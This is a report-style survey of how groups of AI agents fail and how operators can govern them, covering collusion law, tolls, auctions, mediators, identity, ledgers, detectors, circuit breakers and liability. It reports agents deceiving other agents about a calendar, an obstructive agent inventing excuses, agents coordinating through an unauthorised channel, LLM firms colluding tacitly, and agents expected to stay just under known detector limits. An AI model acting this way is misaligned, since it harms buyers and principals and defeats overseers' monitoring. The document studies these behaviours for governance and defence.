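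New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects prices or lease information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law, so prosecutors need not show that landlords agreed with each other. The law is also not limited to confidential data. An AI agent that learned only from its own landlord's vacancies would fall outside the law, but it is less clear whether one that gathered rivals' advertised rents would.

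Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. The United Kingdom's Competition Act has a similar rule. Both leave firms free to adapt independently to what competitors do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm much like a direct exchange, and they hold firms responsible for what their algorithms do. A firm therefore cannot blame its software for a cartel, but a violation still requires coordination between firms.

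European advisers had considered going further. A British government panel, quoted by Clark and Ershov, wrote in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating by themselves. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission had suggested that, if such evidence appeared, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. The petrol study is evidence of this kind, although it cannot rule out a shared vendor.

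Some economists would prohibit particular pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. An authority may be able to inspect a program's rules, unlike a manager's intentions, and could test how the program responds to a rival's price cut. But it is hard to decide which responses to forbid. The German stations kept margins high partly by matching cuts within minutes, yet competition is also supposed to make sellers match a rival's lower price. A ban on fast matching could stop some sellers from lowering their prices. An authority would have to show that the matching is meant to discourage cuts, which is much harder than showing that it is fast.

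## Rules, prices and mediators that change what agents choose

When agents overload a road or an inbox, whoever runs it can change the rules, payments or information under which the agents choose. Game theorists call a third party that does this a mediator. Courts cannot punish these agents for an agreement, as they can sellers, because the agents have not made one.

### Tolls equal to the delay imposed

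In Braess's network, adding a link with zero travel time between two routes raises every driver's travel time from 1.5 to 2. A toll can undo this without closing the link. The travel time on a narrow link is x, the share of drivers who use it, so the combined travel time of its users is x². Adding drivers raises this total at a rate of 2x, of which x is the added drivers' own travel time and x is the delay to everyone else on the link. Drivers already take their own time into account, so the operator charges them x for the delay.

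If half the drivers take each of the old routes, x is 0.5 on both narrow links.

| Route | Travel time | Tolls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Crossing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Drivers no longer gain by crossing. If a tenth of them crossed anyway, crossing would cost 2.2 and the old routes would cost 2.1, so those drivers would switch back.

Each driver's cost is still 2, but a quarter of it is now money instead of lost time. If the operator refunds the revenue equally, each driver gets 0.5 back and the net cost falls to 1.5. If the operator keeps the money, the drivers are no better off than before the toll.

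To set the toll, the operator must know how much traffic each link carries, how quickly delays grow as traffic increases, and what the delayed drivers' time is worth. It doesn't need to know how drivers or agents make decisions. A user can't avoid a per-trip toll by opening several accounts, but could use fake accounts to collect extra refunds.

Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax lower than the harm leaves part of it unpriced. In Braess's network, though, a toll of half the correct amount still removes almost 90% of the waste. A third of the drivers cross, and the average travel time is 1.56.

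However, a charge equal to the harm does not always break a bad equilibrium. When two assistants share a rate-limited service and both send three copies of each request, one assistant's two extra copies save its user three seconds and delay the other user by two. A charge worth two seconds would not stop it from sending them, because they save more than that. A flat price worth 1.6 seconds per request would, because the two extra copies would then cost the equivalent of 3.2 seconds, which is more than they save whatever the other assistant does.

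### Who sets the price

A private operator may not charge the toll that is best for drivers, even if it knows what that toll is. Suppose a company owns only the crossing link in Braess's network. A toll of 0.5 on that link would stop all crossing, but the company would earn nothing. It earns the most by charging 0.25. Half the drivers then cross, and each driver's time and tolls total 1.75, compared with 1.5 if the link were closed.

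Experience with road pricing is encouraging but only partly relevant. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites reviews that found the benefits of road pricing to exceed its costs. Most of the benefit came from people driving less, which depends on alternatives such as public transport, and little came from drivers choosing better routes. For an overloaded inbox, lower demand may be what the recipient needs, as long as the useful messages still arrive.

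A tax on AI use in general would be a poor substitute for a toll. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, carbon emissions and computing, as well as a "token tax", proposed by Korinek and Lockwood, on the tokens (pieces of text that models process) that companies sell. Under a token tax, an agent that wrote one long, useful report would pay more than an agent that sent a hundred short enquiries to busy contractors.

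### Auctions for faster service

Computing capacity for language models is itself a shared resource. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week by March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When a provider cannot serve everyone at once, it usually offers two or three levels of priority, each at a fixed price.

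In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose letting users bid for priority instead. Each user bids the amount that moving their request from the back of the queue to the front is worth to them. Suppose three users bid 6, 4 and 1 cents, and moving from the back to the middle is worth half as much to each as moving to the front. The provider serves the highest bidder first and the lowest last. If the highest bidder had bid nothing, the other two would each have moved up one place, gaining 2 cents and 0.5 cents of value, so the highest bidder pays 2.5 cents. By the same rule, the middle bidder pays 0.5 cents and the last pays nothing.

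As with the toll, each user pays for the loss their bid causes the others, and does best by bidding honestly. If the highest bidder claimed that speed was worth only 3 cents, they would save 2 cents but lose priority worth 3 cents.

Serving requests strictly by bid would waste computing power. Servers run faster when they handle requests with the same opening text together, so the auction groups such requests and ranks the groups by average bid. Harris and colleagues tested this on a working server with simulated values for the requests. Compared with an order that ignored bids, the auction raised the total value users got from priority by 12% to 18.6% when the values were independent, and by up to 100% when they were not. Average delays hardly changed, whereas serving strictly by bid made them up to 12 times as long.

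The guarantee of honesty covers bids but not how users write their requests. Suppose one user bids 10 cents on a request and another bids 4. A third user could bid zero and copy the opening of the 10-cent request to join its group. The group's average bid would then be 5 cents, so the third user would be served before the 4-cent bidder for free. The auction also charges only for moving up the queue, not for joining it, so the provider still needs a price per request to discourage duplicates.

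Users with small budgets can lose out even when their requests are urgent. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding agent that makes a fixed budget last by scaling down its user's bids. If a request is worth 10 cents but the agent can afford to bid only 30% of the value, it bids 3 cents, and the auction serves a richer user's less valuable 4-cent request first.

The auction also weakens the provider's incentive to add capacity. In the example, the provider earns 3 cents because there is a queue. If it bought enough capacity to serve all three requests at once, it would earn nothing from the auction.

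### Too few bidders, or bidders who hold back together

Auctions rely on competition. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a simulated chain of translation agents that paid for one another's work through auctions. When a step had only one buyer, that buyer bid almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their computing costs and went bankrupt. Adding competitors with slightly different costs at each step solved the problem.

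Even with several bidders, agents may learn to bid less together. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity, with each agent's share proportional to its bid. In a game with two agents that each valued the whole capacity at 2, the equilibrium was for both to bid 0.5. Each would then get half the capacity, worth 1, and gain 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half the capacity but gain 0.9.

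Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Others received a prompt that explained the benefit of lower bids and suggested punishing rivals who bid high. These agents lowered their bids together and approached the best result for both. Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, but for the seller of the capacity it amounts to collusion among buyers. The experiment shows that the agents could carry out this strategy when the prompt described it, but it doesn't show whether they would discover it themselves.

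In larger groups, agents came close to the best joint result when they could see each other's bids, but not when they saw only the total. An operator could therefore make this kind of coordination harder by publishing only the total.

### Quotas, signals and lotteries

An operator can also ration access without charging for it. The table compares three ways to do this with an auction.

| Instrument | Failure it addresses | What the operator must know | How agents could evade it |
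|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Floods of requests, or a common stock that runs out | Total capacity, and who uses how much | Spread requests over several accounts |
| Limited signals | Recipients cannot tell which applicants are serious | Who each applicant is, and how many signals they have sent | Apply under a second identity |
| Lottery | Too many agents try for the same places at once | The number of places, and who has entered | Enter several times |
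| Auction | Urgent and trivial requests get the same treatment | The bids | Hold down bids together |

When agents began writing for their users, the contractor received more enquiries than he could answer. A quota of one message per customer would let him answer them all again, but it would also stop customers from comparing contractors. The right quota also changes with demand, since a quota of two would do no harm if there were half as many customers.

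Mistakes can do more harm when a quota protects a stock that regrows. In the common-pool game, agents can take half of a full stock every round forever. An operator that believed the stock was twice its true size would set quotas that let the agents take all of it in one round.

With limited signals, people can apply as often as they like but can mark only a few applications as serious. The American Economic Association, for example, lets candidates for economics jobs send two such signals. Suppose 100 people apply to all ten employers in a field and each sends two signals. Each employer then receives 100 applications but an average of 20 signals, so it can read the applications with signals first. A signal is informative because a candidate who sends it to one employer can't send it to another. Unlike a tailored letter, it doesn't require two hours of work, which a good candidate may not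 have time for.

Signals can also concentrate on a few employers. If all 100 applicants' agents recommend the same two employers, each of those employers receives 100 signals and learns nothing from them, while the other eight receive none. Signals therefore work best when applicants prefer different employers or when their agents take the competition into account.

A central lottery avoids the overloads and unused places that occur when agents randomise independently. If three agents each try for one place at the right rate, one round in three, they overload it in 26% of rounds and leave it unused in 30%. A lottery assigns it to one agent every round. It gives rich and poor users the same chance, but it can't prioritise urgent requests over trivial ones. If three users value the place at 6 cents, 4 cents and 1 cent, a lottery yields an average value of 3.67 cents, compared with 6 cents in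 an auction with honest bids.

The rate-limited service that took requests in random order was already running a lottery, which failed because the service could not detect duplicate requests. An agent with one of ten entries has a 10% chance of being drawn first, but submitting two more gives it three of twelve and a 25% chance. If the lottery allows one entry per account and an account costs $1 to open, each entry costs $1. The limit has no effect if accounts are free. Quotas and signals have the same weakness, so they and lotteries all depend on some way to identify the person behind an agent.

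### Rules about which agents people build

An operator can also intervene before agents interact. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats choosing an agent's model and tools as a game in its own right, because the best choice depends on what others use. In the paper's example, two parties use agents to negotiate a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Party 2 can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell in the table gives the payoffs of Party 1 and Party 2, after costs.

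| | Party 1: strong | Party 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Party 2: strong, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Party 2: cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Party 2: strong, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Party 2: cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Party 1 always does better with the cheap model, and Party 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where the payoffs add up to 7.80. Both parties would do better if they both used strong models and no tool, but neither has a reason to switch on its own.

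If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47. The total rises because the tool costs 0.91 but adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract. Without the ban, Party 2 buys the tool because it also shifts about 8% of the contract's value from Party 1 to Party 2.

The ban also lowers Party 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, while Party 1's rises from 3.90 to 4.62. If Party 1 transferred 0.20 to Party 2, both would be better off than before the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could require that nobody lose from its intervention.

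The platform has to know the costs and benefits to choose the right ban. If the tool's price fell below 0.24, banning it would lower the total. Party 2 might also look up prices with another program, so the platform can enforce the ban only if it controls which tools the agents can reach. The payoffs come from parameters chosen for the example, so it shows that a ban can help but not how often one would.

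### Promised payments that nobody collects

A mediator can sometimes change a result by promising money that it never has to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two parties who must choose a communication format for their agents. Party 1 prefers free-form language and Party 2 prefers a structured format, but both lose if the formats differ.

| | Party 2: language | Party 2: structured |
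|---|---|---|
| Party 1: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Party 1: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both parties using the same format is an equilibrium, whichever format it is, and their payoffs then total 8. They may instead choose at random, because neither knows which format the other expects. In that equilibrium, their formats clash about half the time and their payoffs total only 1.83 on average.

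The mediator promises Party 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and Party 2 chooses the structured format. This raises Party 1's payoff in that case from −2 to 4, so language is its best choice whatever Party 2 does. Party 2 can work this out and also chooses language, so the mediator doesn't have to pay the bonus.

The parties must believe the promise, so the mediator needs to have the money even though it expects to keep it. The bonus must also not exceed 12, or the parties could gain by mismatching on purpose and sharing the money. The mediator also decides which party benefits more, since a similar promise to Party 2 would lead both to choose the structured format. Each party would pay up to 2 to be favoured, so a dishonest mediator could sell its promise to one of them.

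An unpaid promise works here because a shared format is already an equilibrium, and the parties only need to expect the same one. But mutual restraint is not an equilibrium for two assistants that send duplicate requests, so a mediator would have to actually reward restraint or charge for extra copies.

### Recommendations that agents want to follow

A mediator can also settle the choice of format fairly and without money by flipping a coin and recommending either language to both parties or the structured format to both. Each party gets 4 on average. If one party deviates while the other complies, the deviator's payoff falls from 5 or 3 to −2. This is a correlated equilibrium, Robert Aumann's 1974 term for a pattern in which no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs.

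Language models may need this help more in some games than in others. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of the same model could coordinate without communicating. In two-player games they often did better than the Nash equilibrium predicts, especially when they had to match. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse when the two players preferred different ways to match, as in the format example, and when they had to make different choices from each other.

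Recommendations could also keep agents from crowding onto one road. If a mediator sends half the drivers to each of two identical roads, nobody gains by switching alone. The mediator must give drivers different advice, because if they all followed the same advice they would end up on the same road. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) applies a related idea to freight markets, managing congestion by changing the information in agents' prompts.

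But no recommendation can make self-interested drivers avoid the crossing route in Braess's network, because crossing is faster whatever the others do. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that correlated equilibria in such games are the same as Nash equilibria when each user is too small to affect traffic. They therefore simulated a recommender that influences how agents learn. In each round, it sent a signal to each of 100 to 900 Q-learners, which kept a separate set of travel-time estimates for each signal. The recommender knew all these estimates and chose signals that made crossing look worse than it was.

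The average travel time settled very close to the optimum when the recommender had 93 possible signals, but with only three it did about as well as no recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that a real recommender would not know every agent's estimates, and they warn that an operator could use the same method to steer agents towards its own goals. Even if the operator means well, the method works by misleading each agent about its best route, so a user who noticed would have a reason to switch to another agent.

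A platform may also withhold information to keep agents from acting alike. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, a platform knows what users want and advises the designers of several agents. Each designer only wants to match users' preferences, but the platform also wants the agents to differ, so it adds noise to its advice. When there are ten designers and the platform weighs its two aims equally, the advice removes only 55% of each designer's expected loss, although the platform knows enough to remove all of it.

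### Delegation and contracts between language models

Agents can also hand their decision to a mediator that acts for everyone who joins. Suppose a mediator announces that if two users both join, it will send one request for each. If only one joins, it will send three copies of that user's request. When both join, they wait 6 seconds each. A user who stays out while the other joins competes with three copies and waits at least 7 seconds, so both have a reason to join.

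This is harder with ten users. If one user stays out and sends three copies while the mediator keeps sending one for each of the other nine, the outsider waits 13 seconds and the members wait 26. The mediator can discourage this by threatening to send three copies for every member, which would make everyone wait 31 seconds. But carrying out the threat would make members wait five seconds longer, so the mediator has to commit to it in advance.

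*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation and other mechanisms with six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which cooperating helps the group but lowers the individual's own payoff. For the mediator and contract mechanisms, the agents proposed terms and voted on them. A contract sets payments between players based on their actions. For example, if cheating a cooperative partner raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3, a contract that makes the cheater pay the partner 2 removes the incentive to cheat.

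In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated population has shifted towards the more successful models.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, two versions | 0.23 and 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
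| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always acted selfishly. With a mediator or contract, competition between models increased cooperation, whereas competition had eliminated cooperative strategies in Willis and colleagues' large groups. The weaker models often failed to delegate to the mediator even when doing so was in their interest, which partly explains why contracts did better at first.

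These games had only two or three players, and the program enforced every contract and every mediator's plan. On the open internet, someone would have to collect the payments and check what each agent did. Unanimous consent is also unlikely in larger groups. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of accepting a contract, three agents will all accept it 97% of the time, but 256 agents only 8%.

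Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude against outsiders. Competing sellers could sign a contract that fines whoever cuts prices, or delegate their pricing to a mediator that keeps prices high as long as they all take part. This would resemble the shared pricing software in the RealPage case, though the sellers might call it cooperation. Whether a mediator improves welfare therefore depends on whether its rules take outsiders' interests into account.

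## Identity, monitoring and interruption across many agents

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, a single program enforced every agreement. The open internet has no such program, so anyone who wants to enforce a quota or a contract first has to link each agent to a responsible person or firm and record what the agent does. Because groups of agents cause many of the harms, enforcers also have to detect patterns across agents, interrupt them in time and decide who pays for the damage.

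Coordination infrastructure means the systems and rules outside any single agent that are used to identify, monitor and interrupt agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) uses the narrower term "agent infrastructure" for the technical systems and shared protocols. The paper gives them three tasks: tying actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

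### Linking an agent to someone responsible

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes strict identification for agents, which would trade in markets separated from the open internet by monitored gateways. Each agent would sign its messages with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the agent's public key. A central directory would list each public key with the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, and agents outside the directory could not trade. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents, so an owner could not escape responsibility by having one agent start another.

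The link to a legal identity matters more than the key. Anyone can generate a thousand keys in a moment, so a lottery that allowed one entry per key would be as easy to flood as one with free accounts.

Some uses don't require full identification. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent in their place, and that the agent should identify itself and its principal. But if a person could read a page anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let the agent prove that someone has authorised it without naming that person. This proof is enough for reading a page but not for enforcing a quota per person, because the platform has to know when two agents serve the same person. A trusted issuer could solve this by giving each person a single pseudonym for each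 platform.

A signature identifies the sender of a message but doesn't guarantee that the message is true. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* by Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), one agent falsely told another that an appointment in its principal's calendar had been cancelled. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, the recipient acted on the claim in every run. When one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the deception worked in 20% or 30% of runs, depending on which model the deceiver ran on. The researchers had refined their attack only on the GPT agents, so the gap may overstate the difference between the models.

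### What current protocols provide and leave out

Two protocols already connect many agents. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, links an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, carries messages between agents. Chugh and colleagues object that A2A and similar protocols connect agents but do nothing to make their conversations succeed, and that A2A supports only one-to-one messages.

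Researchers tested honest agents by having them arrange a meeting between a professor and up to seven teaching assistants, with ten runs per setting. With seven assistants and a separate memory for each conversation, groups running entirely on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 20% of runs. Groups in which one agent ran on Opus 4.8 never succeeded, because the professor's agent could not combine the replies. A memory shared across conversations raised these groups' success rate to 90%.

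A group channel that delivered every message to all agents in the same order cut the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 10 in the groups with Opus and by a factor of 20 to 25 in the others. But the agents still talked over one another, because each could start writing a reply before it had received the latest message.

Chugh and colleagues therefore propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers: verified identities, ordered group messages, a filter for suspicious messages, agreed rules for each task, and institutions that investigate and punish misconduct. The rules for a meeting might state how many people must accept before it goes ahead. The experiments included ordered group messages but not the complete harness.

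| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Login and permission standards; signed digital credentials | A common way to identify an agent and its principal on every platform |
| Communication | Model Context Protocol, A2A | Reliable group messages and rules for particular tasks |
| Records | Logs that each company keeps for itself | A common format, and access for an overseer |
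| Detection | Monitoring by individual platforms | A view across platforms |
| Interruption | Blocks and rate limits on individual platforms | A way to stop work that an agent has delegated elsewhere |

Standards for messages are further along than standards for identity. The messaging standard A2A had reached version 1.0.0 by July 2026. For identity, Pattison and colleagues suggest extending existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password, and they consider this technically feasible. But in August, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards, which their recommended controls depend on, as a gap. Cloudflare has proposed its own way to recognise properly identified agents, so one company's method could spread before a common standard exists.

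Legislation is at an equally early stage in the United States. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an "AI AGENT Act" on 29 June 2026, and Pattison and colleagues knew of no state legislature that had taken up the subject.

### Recording interactions

A useful record has to survive attempts to change it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend an append-only ledger, where agents can add entries but nobody can remove them. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches it. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry and replace every copy that others hold.

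To work out why something happened, investigators also need a record of more than the final actions. Tomašev and colleagues want it to include prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment. An investigator could then trace a wrong order back through several purchasing agents to the stock agent that miscounted.

Chugh and colleagues propose instead that each agent keep and sign its own record of every conversation. This avoids a central store of private messages, but an investigator has to collect the records to see a pattern. In another of their experiments, the agents of five students each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, but together the answers could reveal the professor's whole week to a stalker. The professor's agent disclosed free times and named events on the calendar in every run.

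A ledger protects only the records entered in it, and agents can communicate outside it. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that agents in a test environment had coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Message records are also of little help against tacit collusion, because the sellers don't exchange messages. To detect it, an overseer needs data on their prices, sales and costs.

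### Detecting a collective pattern

The data needed to detect a failure depend on how it arises, and often no single party has all of it.

| Failure | What to measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion trap | Requests per principal, waiting times, share of requests answered | The service that receives the requests |
| Interdependence cascade | How many further failures or reactions each one causes | Nobody, unless one organisation runs all the agents |
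| Tacit collusion | Prices, costs and responses to a rival's price cut | Platforms see prices, but only sellers know their costs |

Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has less control when its agents deal with outsiders. It can inspect and stop all its own agents, but in a shared environment it needs the other members' consent, and on the open internet it depends on public infrastructure that it doesn't control.

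Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose sellers collude in 20 of 1,000 markets, and a detector flags 90% of the collusive markets but also 5% of the competitive ones. It flags 18 markets correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three quarters of the alarms are false. An overseer could reasonably start an investigation based on such an alarm, but not impose a fine automatically.

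Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for payments that travel in a circle and for similar prices among supposedly independent sellers. Neither sign is proof. For example, sellers with the same costs also charge similar prices when they compete.

### An experiment with automatic sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested recording, detection and punishment together in the two-good market where language models had earlier divided the goods between them. The price of each good was $100 minus half the total quantity produced. Each of the two firms could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, up to 100 units in all. In every round, each firm's agent chose how much of each good to make. It could see the last 30 rounds and its own notes but could not send messages.

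At the competitive equilibrium of this market, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and the price is about $63. If the firms divide the market in the most profitable way, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. This raises the price to $70 and each firm's profit from $1,444 to $1,800 a round.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, the prompt also included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring the agents. In the third, a separate program enforced a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

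Every firm starts in good standing. A detector with fixed formulas looks for four signs: firms that change their quantities together, quantities that stay unusually similar across firms, one firm's dominance of a good, and a firm's concentration on one good. When it finds enough evidence, the program moves the firm along this sequence:

1. A warning, which costs nothing.
2. A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, depending on the firm's record, and at least $200.
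3. Suspension, which forces the firm's production to zero for several rounds.

A firm can also earn a credit, which lowers its fine by one level, by improving for two rounds in a row. Warnings and suspensions expire after a time. An append-only log records every step, and each prompt includes a notice of the firm's status, its rival's status and how to recover. The program changes an agent's chosen quantities only when it suspends the firm.

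Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence. Let p be the probability that evidence leads to a sanction, S the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ the extra profit from collusion. Collusion does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

In this market, each firm gains at most about $356 per round (Δπ). If the fine is 100% of an $1,800 profit, a 20% chance of punishment in each round is enough to deter the firm. At the 35% rate, the fine is $630 and the chance has to be at least 56%. But if detection takes five rounds, the firm has gained almost $1,800 by then, so the sanction has to outweigh the gain from all five rounds, not just the last.

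### What the sanctions changed

Six pairs of firms played, three with the same model on both sides (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three with different models. Each pair completed 15 runs per condition, so each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), using concentration and specialisation relative to the competitive equilibrium. The last row of the table shows the share of the more specialised firm's output that came from one good, converted from the researchers' average for that firm. At the competitive equilibrium, that share is 64%.

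| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Share of output in one good | 82% | 81% | 67% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written prohibition lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

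The threat of punishment alone was seldom enough. The program acted against firms in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

The experiment is strong evidence that sanctions changed what the detector measured, but weaker evidence that they protected buyers, because the score uses the same two measures that triggered sanctions, concentration and specialisation. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", so part of the improvement may come from this repeated advice. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

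Specialisation does not always raise prices. In the original version of this market, one firm often made about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. The demand formula then gives a price of $57.50, which is lower than under competition, and each firm earns slightly less than its competitive profit. The result would still score as severe collusion. Total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than without rules, but this does not show that prices fell, because fines reduce profit regardless of prices and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report what buyers paid.

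Agents might learn to satisfy a collusion detector without competing. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit they know, so they would keep the exact triggers secret. But secrecy also makes it harder for firms to comply with the rule or challenge a mistaken fine.

The governance graph is public, but the notices that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reproduce describe the monitored behaviour without giving numerical limits. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that know the limits. One limit is quite loose, because a firm can regain good standing while the leading seller of a good still makes 77% of that good's sales, compared with 64% under competition.

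### Interrupting a failure in time

Fines work over several rounds, which is too slow to stop a cascade that grows within seconds. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels of response. The mildest raises fees or limits requests for particular agents or parts of a market, and the strongest pauses all nonessential activity. People investigate before normal activity resumes. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group capturing a large share of a resource.

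To set the trigger, an operator must know how fast the harm grows and how long it takes to stop the agents. Suppose the number of failed agents multiplies by g every minute, the halt takes effect d minutes after the trigger, and the system can tolerate at most H failures. The breaker must then trigger at or below

H/g<sup>d</sup>.

If failures double every ten seconds, g is 64. A system that can tolerate 1,000 failures must then trigger a halt by the 250th failure if the halt takes 20 seconds, and by the 15th if it takes a minute. If it takes two minutes, for instance because a person has to approve it, the formula gives less than one, so even a halt triggered by the first failure would come too late.

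A lower trigger also causes more false alarms. If ordinary faults sometimes disable 20 agents at once, a trigger of 15 stops the system on a normal day. Counting failures is therefore not enough. An operator who also tracks how many further failures each one causes can tell whether a burst is spreading or dying out. This requires current data on which agents depend on which, and such data rarely exist when the agents belong to different organisations.

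Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated. If it has given tasks to three other agents and each of those has passed work to three more, an operator has to find and stop all 13 agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every delegated task and to include a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

A pause helps most when a loop needs uninterrupted activity to continue. The five-second halt in the 2010 flash crash, for example, gave buyers time to place orders. In a congestion trap, a pause can clear the queue, but the agents still have the same reason to fill it again. If they all retry the moment the pause ends, the queue may be longer than before, so an operator should readmit them gradually. Tacit collusion has no sudden surge to interrupt, and at German petrol stations margins took about a year to rise.

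Agents could also exploit a breaker. A seller losing customers might trigger a halt by sending a burst of meaningless transactions. Chugh and colleagues found that one obstructive agent could do a lot of damage even without a halt. When one participant kept inventing reasons not to meet, groups trying to book a meeting succeeded in at most 60% of runs in any setting, and in some settings never. The instructions had not stated how many people had to be available or who could postpone.

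### Assigning liability

Even when records show what every agent did, it can be unclear who should pay for a failure. Suppose 100 agents from different owners each send the same number of requests to a service that can handle 80 such agents, and the service crashes at a cost of $100,000. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the crash. Under a common legal test, a defendant causes a harm only if it would not have occurred without the defendant's action, so none of the owners caused the crash under that test.

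A court or a contract could divide the cost equally, at $1,000 per owner. An equal split is simple when the agents all did the same thing, but harder when one agent made an error, another repeated it and a third acted on it. Tomašev and colleagues take company law as a model because it holds a firm liable as a single entity, without dividing the blame among its employees. This model fits agents that share an owner or a contract. The 100 owners in the example never formed a group, so someone would have to create one, for instance by requiring owners to join an insurance pool before their agents get access.

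Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse those without adequate safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent deposit a bond before it takes on important tasks and lose the money if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If breaking a rule gains an agent's owner $10,000 and the overseer catches one violation in five, the bond has to be at least $50,000 to deter this. The money is then available even if the owner is a company with no other assets. A bond does not help when every agent follows the rules, as in tacit collusion or the crash above.

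When an agent exceeds its instructions, responsibility may shift away from the user. For example, Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent breaches its duty to its user if it collects training data for its developer while working for that user. A record of what the user authorised would help settle such cases.

### Where the remedies conflict

Information that relieves congestion can also help sellers keep prices high. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 per week cannot sustain high prices if price cuts stay hidden for more than six weeks, but a public ledger that showed every sale within a week would remove the reason to undercut. The group channel that helps agents schedule a meeting would also let sellers agree on a price.

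An operator can reduce this conflict by deciding who sees what. Users of a crowded service need current waiting times but not one another's bids. Buyers need current prices, but sellers can then see them too. Records of individual sales can go only to an overseer, and Tomašev and colleagues would restrict information on incidents and weaknesses in the same way. The overseer then holds data that every seller would like to have, so a leak could do more harm than never collecting the data.

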